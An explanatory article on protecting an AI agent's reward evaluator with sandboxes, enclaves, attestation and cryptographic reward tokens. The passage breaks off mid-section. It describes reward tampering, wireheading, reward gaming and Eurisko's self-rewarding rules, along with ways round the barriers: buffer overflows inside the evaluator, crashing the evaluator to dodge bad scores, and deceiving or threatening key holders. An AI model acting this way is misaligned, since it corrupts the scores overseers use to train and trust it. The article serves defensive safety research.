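# Isolating an AI agent's evaluation program in tamper-resistant hardware

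## How an agent's objective can depend on a running program

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions, such as moves in a game, commands on a computer or motions of a robot arm, usually over many steps. Developers often train or direct it with a second program, the evaluator, which returns a numerical score for what the agent has done or proposes to do. High scores are meant to reflect good work, and as long as they do, an agent that gets better at earning them also gets better at its job. But the evaluator is itself software, and an agent with enough access and skill might raise its score by interfering with it. One proposed defence is to put the evaluator out of the agent's reach, behind software restrictions or inside tamper-resistant hardware. How much this could achieve depends on how the score is produced and what happens to it afterwards.

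### From an event to a score

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish between building an agent that is good at optimising reward and building a process that supplies suitable rewards. To supply rewards, sensors or records capture part of an event in the world, an evaluator computes a score from that data, and another process uses the score. For an agent that repairs software, the event is an edit to a file, the record is the log of a test run, and the evaluator may be a short script that counts the tests passed.

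If *s* is the state of the world, the sensors deliver an observation *o* = O(*s*) and the evaluator returns a score *r* = R(*o*). Everitt and colleagues give each function a setting that can change over time. In their model, the evaluator's next setting depends on its current setting, the function the user intended, the state of the world and the agent's latest action. The dependence on the agent's action causes the problem, because it lets the agent change how it is scored.

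When nobody can write down a good scoring rule, developers can train a model to use as the evaluator. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual set-up, in which the model learns what a user wants from the user's feedback on the agent's behaviour, and its output serves as the agent's reward. The model and the agent learn at the same time, so anyone who can influence the feedback can influence the evaluator without touching its code.

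### Three ways to use an evaluator

In training, a learning algorithm uses the score to adjust the agent's internal parameters, making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score acts on the agent from outside, and the agent doesn't have to represent it or aim for it. Tampering becomes possible when the agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward. Everitt and colleagues find this clearest for agents that keep learning while in use. They expect many of their results to apply also to agents that gather data and learn in separate phases, but leave the details to later work.

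A planner, by contrast, runs its evaluator before it acts. It predicts where each available plan would lead, applies a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) to the predictions, and carries out the plan with the highest expected value. The evaluator's number selects a plan without changing the agent. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* states in a footnote that a reinforcement learner whose only goal is expected reward may hijack its own reward function, whereas a utility function, in the paper's sense, encodes value for states of affairs.

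If a utility function rates the agent's observations, doctored observations rate as well as genuine ones. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes instead rating the contents of a world model that the agent learns from both its observations and its actions. The paper acknowledges that designers have to write the function before the model exists, so their specification must somehow match objects that the agent has yet to learn to represent. A planner can either apply its current utility function or predict the number that a later evaluator will return, and only the second approach gives it a direct reason to change that evaluator.

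The third arrangement defines the goal as the output of a specified program, which never has to be run. Christiano (2012) worked out an example in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI system a procedure that determines its values instead of a list of values. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a one-line version, in which the utility of a possible world is how good the author would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

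Christiano replaced the phrase "idealised process" with a computation. *Superintelligence 21*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his proposal. It defines a virtual human as the simplest mathematical system that would match high-resolution data about a real human being, then gives him a large amount of computing power and the ability to copy himself. The agent's goal is whatever value function he would then report. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a 2023 blog post, compares the result to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2^100, which is easy to define and very hard to compute. The agent would have to work from estimates.

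The same post objects that the ethical questions return as modelling decisions. One is whether the virtual human should get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and duller, yet the capacity to suffer seems to be part of what grounds their concern for others. Another is how long the reflection should run, which hardly anyone has intuitions about. Christiano claimed that the scheme was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences", but he did not offer it as an adequate solution to the control problem.

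The output of a fully specified program is a mathematical fact. If an agent's goal is defined by that output, sabotaging a computer that runs the program would corrupt a source of evidence about the goal without changing the goal itself, just as breaking a calculator doesn't change arithmetic. This holds only if the builders manage to direct the agent at the mathematical fact. If its objective is in practice "whatever this machine prints", the objective depends on a running program, and the agent has a reason to tamper with the machine.

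Whether training could instil one objective and not the other is open to dispute. *Superintelligence 21* describes an owner who calls some of an AI system's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to seek the word itself. A value learner, an agent that treats such remarks as evidence about a goal it does not fully know, gains nothing by tricking the owner into repeating the word, because that makes the word worse evidence. One participant in the discussion below the text objected that seizing the reward button fits the training examples just as well as pleasing the person who presses it. Another replied that it depends on the agent's own model, because if the agent believes the owner makes the remark as a result of an action being good, then forcing the remark does not make the action good. The reply seems right about an agent that already has such a model, but it does not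 explain how to produce such an agent.

### The function, the computation and the record

"The agent's objective" can refer to the function that the designers specified on paper, the physical computation that implements it as a program in a particular machine's memory, or the output recorded as a number in a register or file. While everything works, the three agree, and there is little reason to distinguish them.

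The reward a running program computes can differ from the reward its designers specified. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, so the specified function gives one point for each diamond in the goal area and deducts one for each rock. With one diamond and two rocks there, it gives 1 − 2 = −1. The running program stores its two weights, one for diamonds and one for rocks, on tiles of the grid, and the agent can flip a weight between −1 and +1 by stepping on its tile. With both weights at +1, the program returns 1 + 2 = 3 for the same goal area. The best strategy for a standard reinforcement learner in this grid is to set both weights to +1 and then push every rock and diamond into the goal area.

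In the paper's example, the program starts out wrong, rewarding the agent for rocks and penalizing it for diamonds, and a visit to the user's tile would correct it. An agent that walks around the user to avoid the correction is also tampering, although it rewrites nothing. The paper defines tampering as breaking the conditions under which the designers expected the program to match the intended function. The grid's positions and moves alone do not determine which acts count as tampering. Someone also has to specify which part of the world is the evaluator and which conditions ought to hold.

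The record can also differ from both the function's value and the computation's result. Suppose the weights are correct and the program computes −1, but the agent writes 1,000 into the memory location from which the training algorithm reads the score. The function and the computation both still give −1, but the training algorithm uses 1,000.

### Where an agent can interfere

Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the score instead of doing the work that the score should measure. Leike and colleagues list four parts of that process that an agent could target: the feedback that trains the evaluator, the observation the evaluator receives, the code that implements it, and the machine register that holds the result.

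In wireheading, an agent sets its own score directly by attacking the evaluator's code or output. The name recalls 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the brain's pleasure centre through an electrode, neglecting food and sleep. A partial counterpart in software is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player execute arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in theory use it to write itself a higher score from inside the game. In 2018, Leike and colleagues called such examples somewhat contrived and thought the practical danger might depend on how carefully programmers worked. Everitt and colleagues add feedback tampering, in which the agent influences how the evaluator learns or receives updates. Their hypothetical agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own.

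Input tampering leaves the evaluator intact and feeds it false information. In a second version of the diamond grid, the evaluator counts diamonds through a camera with a view of four tiles, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. A self-driving car would be doing the same if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, and then stopped driving. Tampering is a matter of degree, since an agent also changes what the camera shows whenever it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues call it tampering only when the relation between the world and the observation leaves its intended range. They also point out that an agent that shares its camera with the evaluator has a reason not to cover the lens, because it would lose its own view. That deterrent disappears if the evaluator has a separate camera.

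In reward gaming, the agent earns a high score without interfering with the evaluator, by exploiting a flaw in what the evaluator measures. If the diamond rule paid one point each time a diamond crossed into the goal area, the agent could score by pushing a single diamond in and out repeatedly. Leike and colleagues reproduce a real case from Atari games, in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the score from the reward model rose while the true game score fell sharply.

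Researchers draw the boundaries between these terms differently. Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a kind of gaming, because the evaluator is intact and only its input is false, while Leike and colleagues class interference with observations as tampering. The classification matters in practice because the remedies differ. A more accurate evaluator helps against gaming, whereas Leike and colleagues suggest that tampering may call for stronger software and hardware around the evaluator and the feedback that trains it.

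An agent can have a reason to tamper without valuing sabotage for its own sake. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. By that definition, tampering can be an instrumental goal even for an agent whose assigned task is harmless.

### Four barriers

A sandbox is a restricted software environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it. If the agent runs inside a sandbox and the rest of the chain is outside, the sandbox could protect the evaluator's code, the stored score and any sensor or record the agent doesn't need to touch for its task.

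An air-gapped computer has no network connection to other computers, so data move in or out only when people carry them or deliberately open a channel. An air gap could protect the evaluator's code and the score from remote attack, at least until the score leaves the machine to be used.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected area of a computer. The rest of the machine, ideally including the operating system, cannot read or change what is inside. An enclave could protect the evaluator's code while it runs, and the score until it leaves the enclave.

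Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which program was loaded in an enclave. It does not block tampering by itself, but it could protect the evaluation by letting whoever uses the score reject any score that came from a substituted program.

None of the four can guarantee accurate camera footage or fix a badly chosen rule. Leike and colleagues think stronger software and hardware could plausibly solve tampering. Everitt and colleagues agree that developers can isolate or encrypt the reward process, but do not expect such measures to "scale indefinitely with agent capabilities", because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. If they are right, isolation delays the problem. Isolation might instead remove the problem, if an agent that cannot reach its evaluator has no better option than doing the work. It might also just move the problem, if the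 agent manipulates the camera or the feedback, or exploits flaws in the rule.

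## The case for putting the evaluator in protected hardware

An agent that rewrites its evaluator has changed data it had no permission to change, a kind of problem computer security has dealt with for decades. Banks, for example, keep account balances on machines that customers cannot write to, and let customers change a balance only through transactions the bank checks, so the balances stay correct even if some customers are dishonest. Proponents of isolating the evaluator would protect an agent's score in the same way.

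The argument relies on few assumptions about the agent. To set its own score, an agent needs some path from its actions to the evaluator's code or output. If engineers close every such path, the agent can get a high score only from a working evaluator, however strongly it pursues one. The designers then don't have to find out what goals the agent learned in training, which are hard to inspect.

The evaluator can also be far simpler than the agent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) warns that bugs become more likely as code grows more complex, and that a workable attack on the reward function becomes more likely as the agent and its available strategies grow more complex. Designers may have little control over the agent's complexity, but they can often keep the evaluator short, with one kind of input and a single number as output, so that engineers can check it line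 by line.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a study of the infrastructure on which developers test agents, states the security view most directly. It uses "reward hacking" as an umbrella term for tampering and gaming, and treats it as both a failure to choose a good objective and a failure of integrity somewhere along the path from what the agent can see or change to its final reward. One of its headings reads "The fix is a boundary, not a patch". A patch blocks one trick after someone discovers it but leaves the underlying problem, whereas a boundary sets in advance what may pass from the agent to the evaluator.

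### From Eurisko to the sandbox

The idea of protecting the evaluator is about as old as the problem it addresses. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that looked for discoveries in many fields and could revise its own rules and goals. Lenat often left it running overnight and found it idle in the morning. It had changed its rules of judgement so that avoiding errors counted for as much as making new discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Another time, Eurisko produced a rule that searched for highly rated rules and listed itself as one of their proposers, so Eurisko gave it partial credit for almost everything that went well.

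Lenat separated the source code of the reward function from the code that Eurisko could modify. Yampolskiy's survey *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, accepted by a journal in 2013, lists this separation under "inaccessible reward function", together with hiding, encrypting or hardwiring the function. He points out that people and higher animals have typically had no direct access to their own DNA or neurons either. He thought the approach would probably work for all early agents and for any agent below human intelligence.

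He expected it to backfire with superintelligent systems, for three reasons that he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent without access to its reward function may be less capable than an unrestricted one. It would probably break the security measures or get someone else to do so. And if it realised that its designers had deliberately limited its access, it might try to influence them by any means necessary. Designers might accept the loss of capability, which seems small for an agent whose work never requires editing its own evaluator. The other two reasons are more serious, but they concern agents that can outwit the people who guard them, so they do not undermine his favourable verdict on weaker agents.

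Some of the alternatives in the survey have weaknesses that make an external barrier look better. One lets the agent edit its reward function but soon restores the original, and Yampolskiy notes that the agent could make one temporary edit after another. Competition between agents might eliminate the ones that wirehead, but not if a single superintelligence had no rivals. Many researchers at the time believed that an agent able to foresee the results of changing its goals would refuse to change them. Yampolskiy replied that no agent predicts perfectly, and that even if a machine judged such changes correctly 99% of the time, at trillions of decisions a second it would make a mistake as soon as someone turned it on. The calculation is loose, because very few of those decisions would be about the reward function, but it does give a reason to want a barrier that works even when the agent's own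 judgement fails.

Amodei and colleagues open their discussion of reward hacking with an agent that finds a buffer overflow in its reward function. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data, which can let an attacker overwrite adjacent memory. They write that, to the agent, this is just how the environment works, and exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy. Their ten preliminary responses include "careful engineering", which covers testing, formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) and a sandbox that isolates the agent from its reward signal.

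"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says only that a sandbox "could also be useful" and that designers should not expect engineering to catch every bug. Two of the paper's other suggestions would strengthen a sandbox. Designers could compute the same reward on several different physical devices, so an agent would have to subvert all of them. They could also deliberately leave a few plausible weaknesses open and stop the agent if it exploits one, although a very capable agent might recognise the trap.

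The paper also argues that no barrier can be perfect. Even an abstract score must be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, so some sequence of actions can always physically replace the computation. Security engineers accept that any lock can be broken, and they ask how much a break-in would cost and who could afford it.

By 2018 the evaluator in many proposals was a trained model. Leike and colleagues suggested stronger protection for that model and the feedback that trains it. They also suggested giving the user's instructions a separate, privileged channel, which would be easier to protect than instructions mixed in with the agent's other observations. Feedback is harder to protect than a finished program, which engineers can seal, because an evaluator that is still learning has to accept the right changes and reject the wrong ones. Amodei and colleagues had suggested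 training the reward function in advance and then fixing it, which makes it easier to guard but prevents further learning. A fixed evaluator is also harder to repair when it has flaws, and these can be serious, as when Atari agents learned to exploit a frozen reward model.

### Rewards that an agent cannot forge

While a sandbox protects the place where the score is computed, chapter 9 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a way to make the reward itself impossible to counterfeit. According to an account of the chapter from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, designers give an AI system the final goal of obtaining "cryptographic reward tokens", sequences of numbers that act as keys to ciphers. They create the tokens before they build the system, store them securely, hand them over for good work, and destroy them if the system tries to seize them. Writing a large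 number into a memory register would gain the system nothing, because the number would not be a valid token, and the system would have no realistic chance of guessing a long random one. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group as the notes on indirect normativity, explains that the tokens are used "so that the AI could not wirehead".

The tokens also have to lose value quickly. In Bostrom's example, the first token gives the system 99% of the greatest utility it can ever have, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. Let *U* be the utility the system has yet to collect. The next token is worth 0.99*U*, and all later tokens together are worth at most 0.01*U*. Bostrom supposes that the system always expects at least a 2% risk of losing the next token if it defects and less than a 1% risk if it cooperates. Defecting means doing anything other than its best for its principals.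 It therefore lowers the system's expected utility from the next token by more than 0.01 × 0.99*U* = 0.0099*U*. A plan that secured every later token could bring in at most 0.01*U*, and a cooperating system already expects to collect nearly all of that. So the system cooperates, provided that its utility function has this shape and that it believes the risks are what Bostrom supposes.

Bostrom doubted that this would be enough. People administer the tokens, and the system might take dangerous precautions in case they make mistakes, become incapacitated or lose power to someone else. He also questioned whether people could tell if the results they were rewarding were good for them. Another concern was what he called "esoteric considerations", such as the system's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation.

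If one person holds the tokens, or the key that produces them, an attacker needs to rob or coerce only that person. Secret sharing, a standard technique in cryptography, divides a key among several people. The simplest version, for two people, uses a straight line. The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person holds the coordinates of one other point on the line. The two points together determine the line, and therefore the key. One point alone doesn't help an attacker, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height. Curves of higher degree allow other thresholds, such as any three people out of five. Related methods let the holders jointly sign a reward without ever assembling the whole key.

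But the holders must still decide when to release a token. They do so after seeing a report or a demonstration they approve of, and they signal approval with a physical act, such as typing a passphrase or pressing a button. An agent able to watch them closely enough could copy the act. If the act is just pressing a button, the agent can press it too, however strong the cipher is. Holders who could do the cipher's arithmetic in their heads would avoid this problem, but hardly anyone could. The agent could also deceive or threaten the holders. Splitting the key means it has to deceive more people, but this adds little protection if they all rely on the same report.

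### An evaluator inside an enclave

An enclave can do part of the key holders' job, because the program inside it can hold a secret key and sign a reward only after a particular computation has run. Enclaves are already common. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) mentions the ones that protect fingerprints and keys in phones, and the "confidential computing" that cloud companies sell to customers who don't want to expose their data.

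Using protected hardware for an evaluator depends on measurement. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a program or file. Changing a single character gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a protocol around such measurements for safety tests of language models. A version adapted to an agent's evaluator would work roughly as follows.

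1. An operator starts the enclave from a software image that contains the evaluator, or a loader for it. The hardware measures the image as it loads.
2. The program inside creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it. The hardware then signs a statement containing the public key and the measurement. It uses a secret key that software cannot extract.
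3. An outside party, such as the team that runs the training, checks the signature against the hardware maker's public key. It compares the measurement with that of the program it has reviewed.
4. If both checks succeed, the outside party uses the enclave's public key to send it an encryption key. It can now send the confidential parts of the evaluator, such as a reward model's parameters or a set of hidden tests, in encrypted form.
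5. The record of the agent's work also enters encrypted. The enclave decrypts it, runs the evaluator, and returns the score in a signed statement together with the hashes of the evaluator and the input.
6. The training program accepts a score only if the signature is valid and the hashes are the expected ones.

An old statement could still pass these checks if it were replayed, so the outside party sends a nonce, a random number used only once, with its request and checks that the reply contains the same number. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes enclaves for AI systems that help assess grant applications, describes this protection as a standard part of remote attestation.

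In the diamond grid, suppose the agent changes the correct score of −1 to 1,000 while the score is being sent to the training program. The training program rejects the new score because it has no valid signature. If the agent substitutes a modified evaluator that rewards rocks, the measurement changes and the outside party withholds the keys. If the agent resends a genuine score of 3 from an earlier episode, the training program rejects it because the nonce is wrong.

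All of this assumes that the agent cannot reach the program that checks the signatures. An agent that can switch off the check or overwrite the score afterward doesn't need to attack the enclave. The designers therefore have to protect the training program as well, perhaps by running it on a separate machine or in its own enclave.

### What a signed score proves

Let *R*, *o* and *r* again stand for the evaluator, its input and the score, and let *n* be the nonce. The signed statement contains hashes of *R* and *o*, along with *n* and *r*. If the hardware and the cryptography are secure, the statement proves that an enclave loaded with *R* received *o* in answer to request *n* and returned *r*.

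The statement does not prove that *o* is a true record of the world, because a camera with pictures of diamonds taped to its lens still produces a file with a valid hash. It also does not prove that *R* is a sensible measure of good work. Any flaw in *R* is part of the program that the outside party approved.

An evaluator can also be loaded correctly and still run incorrectly. According to the grant-evaluation proposal, the measurement is a hash of the enclave's initial code and configuration. If data in the agent's work trigger a buffer overflow inside the evaluator, the measurement does not change, and the enclave may sign whatever score the attacker has arranged. An enclave blocks outside access to the evaluator's memory, but the evaluator must still read the agent's work. The careful engineering that Amodei and colleagues recommended is therefore still necessary, and a short evaluator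 is easier to get right than a long one.

### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built their system for a dispute between people. A company may want to show that its model passes a safety test without revealing the model. An auditor may want to keep the test secret, because a company that knew the questions could prepare for them. Users want evidence that the model answering them is the one that passed. All three may also distrust the owner of the computer.

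The protocol has an optional preparation stage and two main ones. In preparation, an enclave can quantise the model (store its parameters with less precision to save memory) and certify that the smaller model came from the original. For the audit, the company and the auditor each check the enclave and send it their encrypted material. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result with an attestation in a public log. When someone later uses the model, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log and signs each answer, together with the user's prompt and the audit result.

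The design should keep the model's parameters and the test data confidential, and its attestation should identify the exact model and audit version. Anyone should be able to inspect the published image and build steps, and users should be able to verify that an answer came from the audited model. Each session should start with nothing left over from earlier ones. The design assumes that attackers can intercept or forge network traffic, or have physical or administrative access to the machine. It does not cover attacks that only stop the service from working.

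The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave technology, and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries of news articles and replies to toxic messages. They also ran the benchmarks on ordinary processors without an enclave and on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs such models. The GPU ran the model at higher precision.

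| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about a tenth, from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens per second on the same number of cores, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. The lack of a GPU made a much bigger difference, since the GPU was about 110 times as fast as the enclave. The paper states that the prototype cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as the GPU. The first figure is consistent with the paper's prices, but 21.7 is approximately the ratio between the ordinary four-core machine and the GPU. The enclave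 cost about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12).

The test results from the enclave were usable but somewhat worse than those from the GPU. Accuracy was lower, and the summaries were less similar to the reference summaries, with a mean score of 0.47 against 0.58. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower precision and a different limit on text length. The rate of toxic replies was nearly the same, at 2.4% in the enclave and 2.6% on the GPU.

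A version on GPUs with enclave support was expected to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. In 2025 such GPUs could not yet combine several chips in one enclave, which limited the size of the model. A real system would also need protection against replay and regular replacement of keys, which the published protocols omit. The pseudocode for the audit lists only the hashes of the model and the audit among the data to be signed, although according to the text the attestation binds them to the result. A system that issues scores would have to include the score in the signed data.

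Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. Researchers have broken enclaves before, and the paper cites several of the attacks. It proposes running the same audit on hardware from different makers, so that each party can later choose which attestation to believe. This strengthens the proof but weakens secrecy, because breaking a single enclave is enough to leak the model or the test. An evaluator that contains no secrets, such as a public script that counts passed tests, would avoid this trade-off. The designers could run it on hardware from three makers and accept a score only if all three produce the same one. This would be one way to follow Amodei and colleagues' suggestion to compute the same reward on different physical devices.

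The slowdown also depends on the evaluator. At the prototype's speed, a language model would take about 109 seconds to write a 200-token verdict in the enclave and one second on the GPU. A training run needs many verdicts, so the delay would matter. A script that counts passed tests doesn't generate text, so the figures for language models are of little use in estimating how much the enclave would slow it down.

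### From dishonest people to an agent that wants the score

Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits to protect tests from dishonest people, not to restrain an agent trying to get a high score. Much of the design still applies to agents, because the people it guards against may own the computer, control its operating system and be able to attach equipment to its memory. An agent usually has none of these advantages at the start. A barrier that stops a machine's owner from altering a program should also stop another program on that machine, unless the agent finds a weakness that the owner missed. Starting each session fresh also prevents an agent from leaving something behind in one episode that affects its score in the next.

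The layout used for audits would have to change for agents. In an audit, the model and the audit code run together in one sandbox inside the enclave. The sandbox protects the enclave's own logic from both, but the protocol has no comparable barrier between the model and the audit code. This may be acceptable for a fixed model that only answers questions. An agent that can run commands might tamper with an evaluator in the same sandbox, so the agent should run outside the enclave, with only the evaluator and its secrets inside.

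Blocked scores also matter more for agents than for company audits. Schnabl and colleagues could leave denial of service out of their threat model because an unfinished audit produces no certificate, so the company gains nothing by blocking it. But if a training program discards episodes without a score, an agent could avoid a bad score by crashing the evaluator. The training program would have to treat a missing score as a poor one, which would sometimes punish agents for faults they didn't cause.

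Training also creates more opportunities for attack. A company might submit a model for audit a few times, whereas an agent in training may send millions of inputs to its evaluator. If one input triggers a bug that raises the score, the learning algorithm will reinforce the behaviour that produced that input, even if the agent never planned an attack.

### Graders and reward models in 2026

Developers can get some of this protection from software alone. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes training a coding agent whose grader is absent while the agent works. For each attempt, the system sets up a sandbox and checks that it is in the right initial state. The agent then works until it finishes or runs out of turns or time. The system copies the grading program into the sandbox from outside only after the agent has exited, then runs the program and deletes it. The reward depends on whether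 the tests pass. Before training, the developers ran all 14,601 of their task environments through the same process to remove faulty ones that would have added noise to the reward.

The paper claims that this removes the main channel for reward hacking in such tasks, because the agent cannot observe its own grader. The timing makes it much harder for the agent to read or edit the grader. But the grader runs in the agent's sandbox, so it may depend on files or tools the agent has changed. An enclave or a separate machine would remove that dependence for the grading program itself, though the agent's work would still have to be passed in.

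Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, verify scores without special hardware. A company that sells scores from a reward model might secretly use a cheaper model or return a score that belongs to a different request. In the researchers' example, a marketplace pays workers according to such scores, and a score alone would not help settle a dispute about payment. Their system attaches a cryptographic proof to each score, which ties it to the request, the committed model parameters and the numerical settings. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the full model. For comparison, the researchers took an ordinary proof that a model had computed an output and substituted details of the request or the service in six different ways. The ordinary proof remained valid each time, but their own checks rejected the substitutions. An enclave's signed statement also needs to tie the score to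 these details, so that a correct score can't be passed off as the score for a different piece of work.

With such a proof, nobody has to trust a chip maker, but the proofs are slow. For reward models with one to eight billion parameters and inputs of 128 to 1,024 tokens, producing a proof took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds, and checking it took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. Liao and colleagues recommend the method for audits and payments that can wait. The proof does not cover the conversion of text into the numbers that the model processes. They also do not claim to prove that the reward model is "well trained, unbiased, or aligned".

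Zheng and colleagues come closest to testing the security view against agents, because they treat the agent as the attacker in their threat model. They trust the computer that runs the evaluation, including its operating system, whereas an enclave is designed to make that trust unnecessary. They selected 456 runs for people to label in detail from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. They then assessed which exploits in those 456 runs each of six standard isolation mechanisms would have prevented on its own.

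Running the grader in a separate environment removed most of the exposure in four of the seven areas of integrity examined. None of the six mechanisms helped with "fail-open" handling, in which an evaluation error produces a favourable result instead of a rejection, or with graders that measured the wrong thing.

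## The case that a barrier becomes one more obstacle to overcome

Critics of isolation accept that a barrier makes tampering harder. They object that it leaves the agent's reason for tampering in place. An agent that plans for a high score will treat a locked evaluator much as it treats a slow network or a difficult task, as something to work around if it can do so cheaply enough. The argument has four premises:

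1. The agent plans its actions so as to raise its score.
2. Control of the evaluator would raise the score further than honest work can.
3. The agent can learn this.
4. A barrier changes the price of control but not its value.

If the premises hold, the agent will attack the barrier whenever it expects the gain to outweigh the effort and the risk of failure. The premises do not imply that the attack would succeed, so the critics can accept that separate graders stop many of the exploits current agents use.

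### Drives and the reward box

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In his account, a system that pursues any goal, however harmless, has reason to model and improve its own workings. As it improves, it will come to express its goals as a utility function and act roughly like an economist's rational agent. It will also protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

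Omohundro expected almost all advanced AI systems to protect their utility functions from modification and their measurements of utility from corruption, though he thought a few exceptional systems would want to modify their own functions. This seems to contradict the critics, but the two views are compatible if an agent values its evaluator's reading. An agent that values diamonds in the goal area has good reason to keep its diamond counter accurate, because a broken counter would mislead it. But an agent that values the counter's reading would want the highest reading, however it comes about. It would then guard the reading against the people who want to correct it, and its drives to protect itself and acquire resources would serve the same end.

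*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, recounts a distinction the researcher Daniel Dewey drew in 2011 between reinforcement learners and observation-utility maximizers. A reinforcement learner treats its reward as the output of a box and tries to predict that output. If the box is an ordinary object within reach, a good enough predictor can also work out what the box would give out after someone rewired it, and a plan that includes the rewiring may then have the highest predicted reward. Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility maximizer, does not treat the utility function as a black box. It resembles a current-function agent, which judges future outcomes by the scoring function it has now. The maximizer can still learn what people value by starting from candidate utility functions that people specify and revising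 its estimates.

According to the survey, "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." An enclave protects the repository, but the agent is still trying to influence the same object. The survey aims for a "stable pointer" to what people value, an indirect reference that does not encourage the agent to attack whatever holds the reference.

Real agents may only loosely fit the premise about planning. *Reward Function Design*, an introductory guide, describes agents that pair a component that acts with a "critic" that learns to predict reward. When such an agent considers a complicated plan, it generally consults the critic, not the reward function. Training makes the critic approximate the reward function, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations, and breaking into an enclave would be unfamiliar to almost any agent. The critic could rate the plan far too low or far too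 high. If the agent did break in and collect a high reward, further training would correct a low estimate. A barrier that blocks every early success therefore also keeps the agent from learning that breaking in yields a high reward. Researchers also dispute whether training produces agents that seek reward at all.

### When tampering can be an instrumental goal

Everitt and colleagues offer a test, based on causal influence diagrams, for the premise that control would raise the score. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision by the agent, a circle for some other feature of the world, and a diamond for the reward. Solid arrows run from causes to effects. Influencing a feature can be an instrumental goal only if the feature lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward.

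In the grid with movable rocks and diamonds, the agent's move can affect the reward by changing either the positions of the rocks and diamonds or the weights stored on the grid. The designers want the agent to work through the positions alone, because the user benefits from the positions and rarely from the weights. Since changing the weights also changes the reward, Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard reinforcement learner "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with them.

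An arrow in the diagram means only that one thing can depend on another, so the diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot establish one. The paper gives an exception in which the path exists but the goal does not. If the evaluator already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it. In a more ordinary case, an agent that already earns 99% of the maximum through honest work has very little to gain.

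In the diagram, a perfect barrier removes the arrow from the agent's actions to the evaluator, so rewriting the evaluator cannot be an instrumental goal. An imperfect barrier makes the agent's actions less likely to affect the evaluator but leaves the arrow in place, so strong and weak barriers have the same diagram. If no real barrier is perfect, as Amodei and colleagues argued, the critics are right about the diagram. But the dispute is largely about probabilities, which the diagram does not include.

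Everitt and colleagues add that these instrumental goals matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them. They leave open whether acting on them requires advanced causal reasoning. A learner could also come across an effective form of tampering and repeat it without understanding why it works.

### The number on the box and the number in the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would come to see its reward as something it can control. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary for general readers in The Conversation, illustrates the argument with a magic box that rates the state of the world and displays the rating as a number from 0 to 1. A camera shows the number to the agent, which chooses its actions to make the number as high as possible.

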